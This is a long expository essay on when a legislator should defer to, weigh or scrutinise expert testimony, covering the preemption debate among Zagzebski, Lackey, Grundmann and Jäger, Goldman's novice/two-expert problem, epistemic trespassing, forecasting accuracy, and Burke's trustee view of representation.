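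Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which people and rats had to guess whether the next light would be green or red. If the light is green 75% of the time, people tend to guess green about 75% of the time, while rats choose green every time. The rats are right 75% of the time, while people who match the proportions exactly are right 62.5% of the time.

Raz added a condition, however, that there is "no other relevant information available". Suppose the representative does have some. She notices three of the six cases in which only the adviser is wrong, and she wrongly overrides him in one case out of 100. She then gets 90 + 3 − 1 = 92 cases right, compared with the adviser's 90, although she would get only 60 right without him.

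So the dispute is about whether novices can tell when to override. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct, and the odds start at six to one against her. If she catches three of the adviser's six errors, she must wrongly override him on fewer than three of the 36 questions where he is right and she is wrong, or fewer than one in twelve. She might manage this if he has misread a table or used figures for the wrong site, but she is unlikely to if she relies on hunches about metallurgy.

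### Lackey's case for treating experts as advisers

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, rejects preemption entirely and argues that an expert's testimony is always evidence to be weighed with everything else. She compares the expert to a witness at a trial. Jurors don't have to believe the witness, and if they did, there would be little point in having a jury. The comparison is of limited help because each side in a trial often hires its own expert, which is a special reason for caution. But it does fit many legislative hearings.

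Against the track-record argument, Lackey points out that some policies would do better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one knows he is wrong, or except when one is certain he is wrong. The first would do better, but nobody can follow it reliably, because being wrongly certain feels the same as knowing. The second is an improvement only if the person's certainty is a good guide. *Preemptive Authority* (2021), Thomas Grundmann's defence of preemption, cites psychological studies in which incompetent people did not notice their incompetence. An overconfident representative who adopted the second policy might end up nearer 84 than 92.

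Lackey's better reply is that a person could follow the authority every time without replacing any reasons, by giving his testimony so much weight that it always outweighs them. The numerical example supports this. The adviser's answer carries odds of nine to one and the representative's own answer odds of three to two, so when they disagree the odds are still six to one in the adviser's favour. A representative who weighs correctly, with nothing to go on but these two answers, sides with the adviser on every question and gets the same 90 right.

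The difference is in how confident she is. When she and the adviser agree, they are right in 54 cases out of 58, or 93%. When they disagree, the adviser is right in 36 cases out of 42, or 86%. A representative who defers is 90% confident either way. Katherine Dormandy made the general point that an authority's opinion together with an independent good reason supports a belief better than the opinion alone, according to Christoph Jäger's survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022), which shares its title with Zagzebski's book.

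This can change a vote. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting if the chance of danger is above 12%, and that danger and safety seemed equally likely before anyone investigated. The adviser says there is no danger, but the representative's own inquiries suggest that there is. If she defers, she puts the chance of danger at 10% and rejects the rule. If she weighs the adviser's view together with her own findings, she puts it at 14% and supports the rule. The 14% figure is correct as long as their errors are independent.

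Lackey also argues that preemption has unacceptable consequences. A person raised in a cult may conscientiously judge that its teachings are more likely to be true than anything she could work out for herself, because the cult supplied the beliefs she judges by. On Zagzebski's account, it is then rational for her to believe the cult's teachings. Jäger replies that an authority must actually be better placed to know, and a cult's leaders are not. He admits that this does not help people who have already picked the wrong authority.

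Another problem is outrageous testimony. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski says the patient may stop regarding him as an authority. Lackey answers that to do so, the patient has to compare the advice with what she already believes about pills, which is weighing. If the doctor's word had replaced her other reasons, she would have no grounds for finding the advice absurd.

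In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey added the case of experts who exploit the trust that deference requires. Jäger gives the example of Larry Nassar, the USA Gymnastics doctor who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. He told patients that the abuse was treatment. A patient who deferred to him about medicine had to set aside her best protection, which was her own sense that this was not treatment.

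Lackey's last objection is that someone who relies wholly on one authority has no reason to collect evidence or listen to critics, so if she stops trusting that authority, she has almost nothing else to base her views on. If a legislator has taken every figure from one regulator for ten years and the regulator is then caught hiding accidents, she won't even know which of her other views to reconsider.

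### Grundmann's narrower preemption

Grundmann, who teaches at the University of Cologne, thinks Zagzebski's answer about the 4,000 pills fails, for much the same reason as Lackey. If an expert's word deprives a reason of all weight, nobody can use that reason to justify distrusting the expert. Grundmann compares this to learning that a red light is shining on objects that look red. Looking again, however carefully, does not help show whether they are red. But he concludes that preemption should cover less, and he offers a different argument for it.

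1. If a novice considers evidence that the expert has already considered, and adds it to the expert's judgement, her conclusion will differ from his.
2. If her conclusion differs from his in this way, it will most likely be irrational.

Therefore, if a novice adds such evidence to the expert's judgement, her conclusion will most likely be irrational.

The first premise is about degrees of confidence. Any reason a novice adds will have some weight, so it will move her confidence at least slightly away from the expert's. The second premise assumes that the expert has seen her evidence and is better at judging it. Grundmann says that a novice who departs from such an expert's judgement has probably counted something twice, relied on something the expert knows to be false or irrelevant, or weighed the evidence badly.

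Suppose the engineer puts the chance that the vessel will fail at 2%, and would have put it lower if not for the cracks in the older vessel. If the representative hears this figure, remembers her photographs of the cracks and raises it to 5%, she is double counting the cracks.

The argument applies only if the novice has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that his judgement rests on matters outside his field, or that the same evidence allows several equally rational conclusions.

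Grundmann thinks these conditions usually hold when a layperson meets an expert. They hold less often for representatives, who may know local facts that the experts lack. A politician in Bangladesh, for example, might have known such facts about the nutrition programme. Jäger doubts that experts have usually considered a novice's reasons, even within their own field. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who carefully calculated a route at 9,500 feet when he was a trainee pilot. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he could not know whether the instructor had thought of the reasons for flying higher.

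Jäger also questions the charge of double counting. He would say that the cracks are one reason and the fact that the engineer based his view partly on them is another, so we can use both. They are two reasons, as he says, but two reasons can carry the same information. Someone who knows the average of ten measurements should not adjust it because she has seen one of the ten.

The first premise of Grundmann's argument is the weaker one. A representative who is good at weighing will ask whether the engineer has already allowed for the cracks. If he has, she will give them no further weight and stay at 2%, as if she had deferred. The premise is true of people who simply add their reasons to the expert's, but Lackey does not recommend that. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argued that people should neither always add their reasons to an authority's nor always replace their reasons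 with the authority's. So Grundmann has shown that novices should often give their own evidence no extra weight, but not that they should stop asking whether it deserves any.

Grundmann responds to cases of outrageous testimony by arguing that an expert's word screens off only reasons that belong to the expert's own field. A novice can still use what she knows about other experts' opinions, logic, and other fields. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, the novice may not rely on her own ideas about meteorology, but she may point out that potatoes grow underground, where the wind can't easily pick them up. A patient told to take 4,000 pills an hour can reason that she would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them.

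Grundmann goes through eight outrageous statements and finds that a novice could reject six of them in this way. The other two are the doctor's claim about the pills and a pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men, if the listener lives in a community cut off from other experts. Grundmann accepts that it may be rational to believe the doctor or the pastor in these cases, but he does not think this is a great embarrassment, because a rational belief can be false.

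He also has a good argument against judging claims by whether they sound outrageous, which is that experts often say true things that sound absurd to everyone else. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers her the chance to switch. About 85% of people refuse because the two remaining doors seem equally good, but switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

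Grundmann's reply works well when other experts are easy to consult and have no stake in the answer. The Nassar case suggests that a restricted thesis like Grundmann's can leave people at the mercy of predatory authorities, though Hexsel has argued that it does not. In 2014 Michigan State University, which employed Nassar, investigated a complaint and cleared him after consulting medical specialists who had ties to him. The investigators had asked other experts, as Grundmann recommends, but they would have done better to give the patient's own account more weight.

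Grundmann keeps the view in his latest book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), but states it cautiously. In his summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he writes that expert testimony "partly preempts" a layperson's critical reasoning. He explains this through higher-order defeat, in which someone learns that her own reasoning on a subject is unreliable and so loses the right to rely on it. He still allows laypeople to scrutinize the experts themselves, which puts him much closer to Lackey's position than Zagzebski's thesis was. Grundmann and Lackey would both let the representative ask whether the engineer works for the company that makes the vessel, but they would disagree about what she should do if she had her own theory about steel.

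### Jäger on understanding

Jäger's main objection to preemption is that it leaves out part of what people want from experts, which is help with understanding. A teacher usually wants pupils to see which of their own reasons were good, which were bad, and how the good ones fit together, rather than throw out their reasons and memorize her conclusions. Jäger calls a person who helps others in this way a Socratic authority, after Socrates, who taught by asking questions. To gain understanding from such an authority, people have to keep considering their own reasons.

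Grundmann replies that a novice can believe the expert first and understand later. The novice practises the expert's reasoning, as if she did not already know the answer, until she can reach it reliably. This is a sensible way to learn physics, but it takes years, and a legislator may have only an afternoon to study a question.

Jäger's view still matters for her because a representative who understands a little can ask better questions. If the engineer explains that the vessel is safe as long as the steel stays above a certain temperature, she can ask what happens when cold water floods in during an emergency. Without overruling him, she may have found one of the six questions in 100 on which he is wrong and she could be right, and he can check it.

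### When the novice is a legislator

Most of this literature is about patients, pupils and churchgoers, who usually face one expert and decide for themselves. A legislator hears several advisers, which raises a difficulty for Zagzebski's view. Lackey points out that if each adviser's word replaces all other reasons, the legislator has no reason left to choose one adviser over another. On Zagzebski's view, Martin Oyler, the imaginary legislator who agreed with each physicist in turn, was deferring as well as anyone could.

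Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time, two others are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A representative who always follows the best adviser gets 90 questions right out of 100. If she follows the majority, she gets about 93, because when the other two both disagree with the best adviser, they are more likely to be right. But if those two are just repeating each other, they count as one, and she should follow the best adviser. In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate, Worsnip adds that Lackey's objections are strongest against deferring to a single expert. It is hard to imagine nearly all the genuine experts in a field saying something obviously absurd, and if they did, it might well be true.

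A legislator, then, should both weigh what experts say and defer to them. She has to weigh her advisers against one another, which requires judging their independence and their records. But she should rarely give weight to her own amateur opinion on the technical question itself.

A legislator must also vote by a certain date. Worsnip describes an argument by Michael Huemer that laypeople should suspend judgement when experts disagree widely, because laypeople won't be able to settle a question that the experts couldn't. This is good advice about belief, but a legislator who suspends judgement still has to vote, and abstaining makes it easier for one side to win. She can instead apply the evidential threshold. If the experts split evenly on whether a hazard is real, a cheap rule against it may well be worth passing, even though she doesn't know which of them are right.

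Another argument against deferring is that legislators vote as a group, and a group can be less accurate when its members all defer to the same adviser. If 101 representatives were each right 60% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 deferred to an adviser who was right 90% of the time, the majority would be right only 90% of the time, because they would all repeat his mistakes. Worsnip mentions this result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, as one possible drawback of widespread deference.

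In practice, the theorem is a weak reason for representatives to trust themselves on technical questions. They read the same newspapers and usually vote with their parties, so their errors are far from independent. And if each of them is more likely to be wrong than right, as most people are about the Monty Hall puzzle, the theorem implies that the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong. The theorem is a much better reason for a legislature to hear from several independent advisers.

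Finally, a representative has to explain her vote in public. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she should not simply assert it, since she can't answer any questions about it. A representative who announces that a reactor is safe because an engineer said so is in a similar position, except that nobody expects her to be an engineer. She can honestly say that she is relying on other people, and explain who they are, whether they agree, and what they checked.

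That may not satisfy everyone. Han van Wietmarschen, whose work Worsnip summarizes, argues that some political deference conflicts with the duty to base decisions on considerations one can justify to all other citizens. A voter who distrusts the engineers will not accept their word as a justification. But if the representative instead offered a technical argument she only half understands, she would mislead people about why she voted as she did. Explaining why the engineers deserve trust is more honest and probably more persuasive.

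### Deferring about a fact and deferring about a vote

The engineer's 2% is an answer to a technical question, but the vote on the licence also depends on the price of electricity, other ways of producing it, and how much risk the people nearby should have to bear.

Grundmann's conditions explain why deferring to experts on how to vote is much harder to defend. An engineer who recommends a licence relies partly on matters outside engineering, so his recommendation no longer screens off the representative's reasons. Worsnip's example is an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads but has no special knowledge of how to balance infections against children's lost schooling. Experts also lack a legislature's power to create duties, so they can't create a duty to pass a law.

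A representative may still vote as an expert recommends without studying the matter further. This can be a reasonable way to save time if she knows that they want the same things. But she is then relying on their shared goals as well as his knowledge, and she should be able to say what those goals are. A representative who accepts the engineers' figures but votes against their recommendation is not dismissing expertise.

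Advisers often present the fact and the recommendation together, as US health officials did in 1976 when they urged President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. A politician in that position can ask how likely the danger is, and then ask separately why that likelihood is enough to act on. She has good reason to defer to the advisers on the likelihood, but she should judge for herself whether it is enough to act on.

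## How someone without technical training can judge experts

A representative has to identify the real experts before she can defer to them or weigh what they say. Suppose two engineers advise her on a series of yes-or-no questions. One is a genuine expert and is right 90% of the time. The other has an equally impressive title but is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because he starts from the answer his clients want. If she can't tell them apart and tosses a coin each time to choose between them, she is right 60% of the time, the average of the two. A colleague who is right 60% of the time without any advice does just as well.

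She doesn't have to be very good at choosing, though. If she picks the genuine expert 70% of the time, she is right 72% of the time. When the engineers agree, she doesn't have to choose. If their errors are independent, they agree on 34 questions in 100 and are right on 27 of those. The genuine expert is right on 63 of the other 66, so her accuracy depends almost entirely on telling the two apart when they disagree.

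Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake one. The philosopher Goldman (2001) described its modern form, the novice/two-expert problem, in *Experts*. Two people who claim to be experts disagree, and a novice must decide which to trust more without relying on her own opinions about the subject.

Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had written that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman answered that a novice who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think one expert's case is better than the other's. Similarly, a juror who didn't see a crime can find out whether a witness was there and whether he needed glasses.

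### Five kinds of evidence at a hearing

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help a novice: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A representative can't check most of an engineer's argument, because it consists largely of what Goldman called esoteric statements, which only people in the field can judge. But when two engineers disagree and one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, she has some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warned against relying on quick, smooth answers, since coached witnesses give them too. Members of Congress usually get five minutes each for questions at a hearing, so an unanswered objection may only mean that the time ran out. She will learn more by sending each engineer's main objection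 to the other after the hearing and asking for a written reply.

Credentials show that other experts once judged a person competent in the methods of the field. Checking them exposes some frauds, but it seldom helps a representative choose between two witnesses at a hearing, because committee staff usually invite people who have credentials. A doctorate also doesn't show that a witness has looked closely at the question at hand. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) distinguishes expertise, which covers a field, from authority on a particular question, which depends on how well founded the expert's belief about that question is. A distinguished metallurgist may have spent only twenty minutes on the reactor vessel under discussion, and the representative can ask him how long he spent.

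Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mostly sponsor analyses of drugs they expect to do well. A committee can ask a witness, under oath if necessary, who pays him. It can't so easily discover a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract grants.

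People also fail to use this kind of evidence when they have it. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) found that every group in the study except students largely ignored conflicts of interest. Such conflicts affected whether students believed a scientific claim, but not how much they trusted the scientist.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. To use them, a novice has to know which of an expert's past answers were right, and Goldman pointed out that some answers become easy to check later. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone who is there on the day will know. If someone keeps predicting such things correctly, or keeps mending machines that nobody else can mend, a novice can infer that he has some special knowledge. She can then extend some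 trust to the people he trained.

As Goldman noted, a juror can't leave the court to look up a witness's past predictions. A legislator often has weeks and a staff to do this, but many of the records are uninformative. Reactor vessels almost never fail, so an engineer who declares every vessel safe will have a nearly perfect record whether or not he inspects them.

Even complete track records can mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin, saw how well everyone had predicted earlier tosses, and moved towards the views of those with the best records. On average, the scientists ended up less accurate than when they relied only on their own tosses, because they moved towards colleagues who had been lucky early on. Soon everyone's predictions were so similar that nobody could tell from the records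 who was better. The scientists did much better if they waited 50 tosses before consulting one another.

Real scientists exchange data and arguments as well as conclusions, so the simulation probably exaggerates the danger. It is still a good reason to be careful with an expert who became famous for one or two correct predictions.

### When agreement adds something

The remaining kind of evidence is agreement among experts, which novices easily misjudge. Suppose a hazard seems as likely to be real as not, and three experts who are each right 80% of the time all say it is real. The chance that they are right is about 98% if they reached their views independently, but only 80% if two of them merely repeated the first.

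An expert who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to report a hazard when it exists as when it doesn't. Each independent expert who reports the hazard therefore multiplies the odds that it exists by four, and three of them raise even odds to 64 to 1. Someone who just repeats the first expert would agree whether the first was right or wrong, so the agreement doesn't change the odds. If the second and third experts each copy the first half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the chance that all three are right is 90%.

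Goldman used this reasoning to argue that a novice shouldn't just count how many people hold each view. A guru and a thousand followers who believe whatever he says count as one opinion. Goldman thought that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, their numbers alone would not justify a novice in believing them.

The philosopher Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agreed that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea. But he rejected Goldman's principle that an opinion adds nothing if it depends entirely on someone else's, arguing that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption.

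A follower who can't assess an expert's advice could still give a novice evidence that it is right, as an invented case shows. A novice thinks an adviser is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50%, so she gives his advice a 70% chance of being right. Then she learns that a hospital director accepts whatever he says. The director can't assess the advice, but she is good at choosing advisers and follows 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The novice can now consider the adviser 80% likely to be a good one, which raises the chance that his advice is right to 82%.

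Goldman's formula can accommodate this case, because it depends on whether the follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right, and a director who chooses well is more likely to do so. It is therefore a mistake to ignore followers altogether, because how they chose whom to follow matters.

Coady explained what is right in Goldman's principle using economists' work on *information cascades*, in which people sensibly copy those who chose before them. If the first few diners pick one of two restaurants, later diners may ignore what they have heard about the food and join the queue. After that, a long queue is hardly better evidence than a short one. So a representative who gets a letter signed by 500 scientists should ask how many of them did their own analysis and whether they all used the same data.

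She also has to decide whose agreement to count. In a 2018 discussion, Lewis and Habryka considered whether God exists. Lewis said that philosophers tend towards atheism, but philosophers of religion, at least in the United States, tend towards belief. He warned that people may "gerrymander" the experts by choosing whichever group gives the answer they want. One protection is to choose the group before finding out what its members think.

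### The case for giving up

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Levy (2024) argues that novices can't solve Goldman's problem and should stop trying. He accepts that all five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people already use them, but he argues that using them well in a serious dispute takes expertise.

Independence is his best example. Scientists have to rely on one another, because nobody can repeat every measurement behind a result. A biologist who accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust isn't a slavish follower. An outsider would need detailed knowledge of a field to tell how much reliance is too much, and the right amount differs between fields such as glaciology and computational linguistics. So when opponents of climate science dismiss the consensus as groupthink, a novice can't work out for herself whether they are right.

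Levy has similar doubts about credentials and records. Frederick Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, yet he disputed the scientific consensus on climate change. Records are hard to judge because experts may disagree even about what happened. One study attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the recession that began in 2008, while others find that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice can't check economists' predictions about how a recession will affect deaths if experts still dispute the effect afterward.

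Levy thinks people use Goldman's evidence to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts the people they appoint, and someone who trusts a contrarian institute trusts its fellows. Both check credentials, but checking more carefully won't help the one who trusted the wrong institution to begin with.

Levy is probably right about disputes that have lasted for years with well-qualified people on both sides. As he points out, if an easy test could settle them, people would have used it by now. But many technical questions before a legislature involve no such dispute. Todd Akin, who said that pregnancy from rape is rare, could have learned otherwise by asking almost any obstetrician. Evidence can also be useful without settling a dispute. In the example of the two engineers, a representative who chose correctly 70% of the time gained 12 right answers in every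 100.

Levy would instead change the environment in which people decide whom to trust. When buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, governments and traders developed institutions that made sellers more reliable. He wants similar institutions for information, so that real experts become more visible than charlatans. The aim is sensible, but a legislature would have to pass some of the rules, and its members would have to decide which institutions deserve support. They are novices too, so they would still have to judge experts for themselves, which Levy tells novices not to do.

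A legislator who gives up choosing between expert witnesses still has to vote. She can start from the view of a standing body with a long public record, such as a national academy, and ask those who disagree what it overlooked.

### Whether public trust helps to make someone an expert

In September 2021 the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15. It thought the medical benefit was too small, given uncertainty about a rare heart inflammation. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended vaccinating children of the same age.

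Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, argue that Goldman's evidence would not have helped a parent much here, because both groups had excellent credentials and could cite experts who agreed with them. The paper also claims that being trusted is part of what makes someone an expert on matters that affect the public, which drew criticism in an exchange in the 2025 volume of the philosophy journal *Diametros*.

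Giubilini and colleagues argue that if experts are defined as people who know the truth, only someone who already knows the truth can identify them. In practice, people believe a claim because an expert made it, and they usually have to do so before anyone can check it. So an expert is someone whose knowledge and conduct justify the public's trust. Being right usually helps but isn't strictly necessary.

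Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues against the view that expertise requires public trust. If it did, nobody could complain that the public distrusts experts, because anyone the public distrusted would not be an expert. And if large parts of the public trusted creationists and evolutionary biologists equally, both would have authority despite contradicting each other. Watson also points to Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth who was right although nobody believed her.

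Watson makes the stronger argument. Giubilini and colleagues describe how people recognise experts, not what makes someone an expert. An engineer may be reliable before anyone has heard of her. If expertise depended on trust, a politician could make her no longer an expert by persuading enough people to ignore her.

But experts' effectiveness depends heavily on trust, and Giubilini and colleagues recommend that they earn it by admitting uncertainty, disagreement and the values behind their advice. Watson doubts that this will work. When hackers released climatologists' e-mails from the University of East Anglia, many people mistook ordinary scientific behaviour for misconduct. Frauds can also imitate candour. Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, focuses on the trustworthiness of institutions rather than the virtues of individual experts. This approach suits a legislator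 better, because she can do more to change an agency's rules than a scientist's character.

Watson also advises novices to ask an expert in a neighbouring field whom they already have reason to trust. An engineer who inspects pressure vessels at chemical plants may not know nuclear reactors, but she will probably notice if a witness says something strange about steel.

### Experts outside their own fields

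An expert in a neighbouring field is useful only if she recognises the limits of her knowledge. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested his claims and did not find the benefits he promised. He accused them of fraud and careless work, while makers of vitamin tablets helped to pay for his campaign.

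Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) names this behaviour. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where he lacks the evidence or skills to judge well. Pauling's case is obvious, but trespassing is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls *hybridized questions*, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, requires geology and climatology as well as the study of fossils. Most policy questions are hybridized.

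Ballantyne considers three defences that trespassers might offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills transfer. He thinks these are rarely good enough. An outsider usually can't tell that a field is worthless without learning a good deal of it, and if one field's evidence were conclusive, the debate would probably be over.

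Skills sometimes transfer from one task to another. In a 1941 experiment, researchers asked boys in Cincinnati to shoot at an underwater target, which isn't quite where it appears to be because water bends light. When the researchers changed the depth, boys who had learned about refraction adjusted in fewer shots than the others. But the same principle applied at both depths. A chemist who moves into medicine faces new principles, and even if all his skills transferred, he still wouldn't know the medical evidence.

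Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects to Ballantyne by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a fair worry, because a field with bad methods could call every critic a trespasser, and statisticians have exposed real errors in medicine and psychology. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, offer a better test than whether people keep to their own field. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to and how. A representative can apply a rough version of this test by asking an outside critic what the specialists say in reply to him. If he doesn't know, she should probably discount his criticism.

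Legislators can also cause trespassing by asking experts questions outside their field. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, criticised the US government for handing questions about artificial intelligence to computer scientists even when they were questions about economics, law or labour. His main example is a task force that Congress set up to plan a shared national supply of computing power and data for AI research, partly to help researchers who could not afford what the large companies had. Whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out is an economic question, but Congress required all 12 members to be technical experts. The task force's 104-page report included detailed plans for running the resource but, by Mittelsteadt's count, only two paragraphs on the problem the resource was supposed to solve.

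He doesn't claim that the plan was bad, and his example supports only the conclusion that the task force needed more economists. He also asserts that computing costs are usually not a substantial barrier to entry. He describes himself as a computer scientist, so a reader who took his advice would check that claim with an economist.

His article also illustrates the risk of mistaking an expert's field. He says senators at a hearing in May 2023 turned to "a trio of computer scientists". The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, a lawyer who was IBM's chief privacy officer; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had founded AI companies. People tend to assume that anyone who talks knowledgeably about a technology is an expert in how it works, and that anyone who knows how it works can predict its effects on society.

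### How well experts predict

An expert can understand a subject well and still be bad at predicting it. The best-known evidence is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, they did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were no better in their own areas than well-informed people from other fields. Forecasters who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one, and famous experts did worse than obscure ones.

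Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency and found that some volunteers were consistently much more accurate than the rest. He called them superforecasters, and few of them were specialists in the subjects they forecast.

His findings are about predictions of events such as elections and wars, so they don't show that a structural engineer is bad at judging a beam. The engineer has tested thousands of beams and learned quickly when she was wrong. Someone who predicts the effects of a new technology such as AI has little of that practice.

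In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and related trends. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
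| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. The experts' forecasts were closer on AI and the superforecasters' were closer on green technology, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Members of the educated public did far worse. Individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that trends would continue, but the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. So a representative should ask for the median of many forecasts instead of one witness's opinion, and also ask what would happen if the present trend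 continued.

The forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100. This limits Goldman's use of track records. A legislator who wants to know whether AI could cause a catastrophe can't find out by trusting the forecasters who were right about the Olympiad.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The median expert expected the figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

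*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's earlier forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. Those leaders had money at stake, so a novice who followed Goldman's advice about interests would have discounted what they said. But AI progressed faster at the Olympiad and on software tasks than the less conflicted experts expected, though the leaders may still be wrong about superintelligence. A speaker's interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

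None of this justifies a politician in preferring his own hunches. The public's median forecast for software tasks in 2026 was 3 hours, which was lower than the experts' forecast and already too low by May.

### How much a representative needs to know

A representative needs some knowledge to use Goldman's list, though she doesn't need to know the periodic table. This is consistent with Crease's view that candidates don't need to know much science. To ask whether three studies are independent, she has to know that studies can share data. To doubt the engineer who has never been wrong about a vessel, she has to think about how often vessels fail. To notice that Congress has asked computer scientists about market competition, she has to know roughly what economists study.

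People who understand the scientific method may also be more willing to listen to scientists. Ballantyne and Dunning's *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* describes research in which the people who dismissed scientists overwhelmingly lacked basic knowledge of the method. Those who understood the method and its limits were more trusting, though education or politics could explain part of the difference. In the 2025 study of conflicts of interest, scientific literacy made students more sensitive to both expertise and conflicts, but its effects in the other groups were mixed. A course in scientific method would therefore not reliably turn a bad judge of experts into a good one.

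Respect for science therefore requires some understanding of how researchers find things out and how they go wrong, though much less than a science degree provides. Martin Oyler, the imaginary legislator who agreed with each physicist in turn, had plenty of goodwill but lacked this understanding, so he would do no better than the representative with the coin. Teresa Bohn knew nothing about reactors but thought to ask how often comparable plants had failed and who had counted the failures. A capable person could probably learn to ask such questions in a few weeks, and then ask them about vaccines and pesticides as well.

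## What experts cannot decide for a representative

Suppose a state legislature has to set the permitted level of an industrial solvent in drinking water. Toxicologists can estimate how many cancers each level would cause, and engineers can estimate what each level would cost to meet. Neither can work out how much the state ought to spend to prevent a cancer. The fourth premise of the argument for respecting science is that a legislature can separate the technical estimates from that decision. If it can't, a representative who accepts the toxicologists' figures may also be unknowingly adopting the aims of people nobody elected.

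### Trustees and delegates

If a representative shouldn't take her aims from experts, she can act as a *delegate*, who carries out the voters' instructions, or as a *trustee*, who uses her own judgement about what would be good for them.

The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774, just after the city elected him to Parliament. Bristol's other member had told the voters that their instructions should bind him. Burke replied that voters' wishes should carry great weight, but that a representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He saw no sense in letting people decide a question when they were perhaps three hundred miles from the debate and had not heard the arguments.

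This is a good argument on technical questions. Suppose the voters tell their representative to support the strictest limit on the solvent, and toxicologists later discover that it harms rats but not people. A delegate would still have to vote for the limit, even though it would help nobody. But Burke also said that a representative should not sacrifice his judgement "to any man, or to any set of men living", which would include toxicologists. A trustee may rely on them, because deciding whom to rely on is part of her judgement, but she remains answerable for the vote.

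Burke conceded that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail, but he thought it was a matter of reason. The vote on the solvent involves both, so his argument gives a representative much more independence in estimating the number of cancers than in deciding how much to spend on preventing them.

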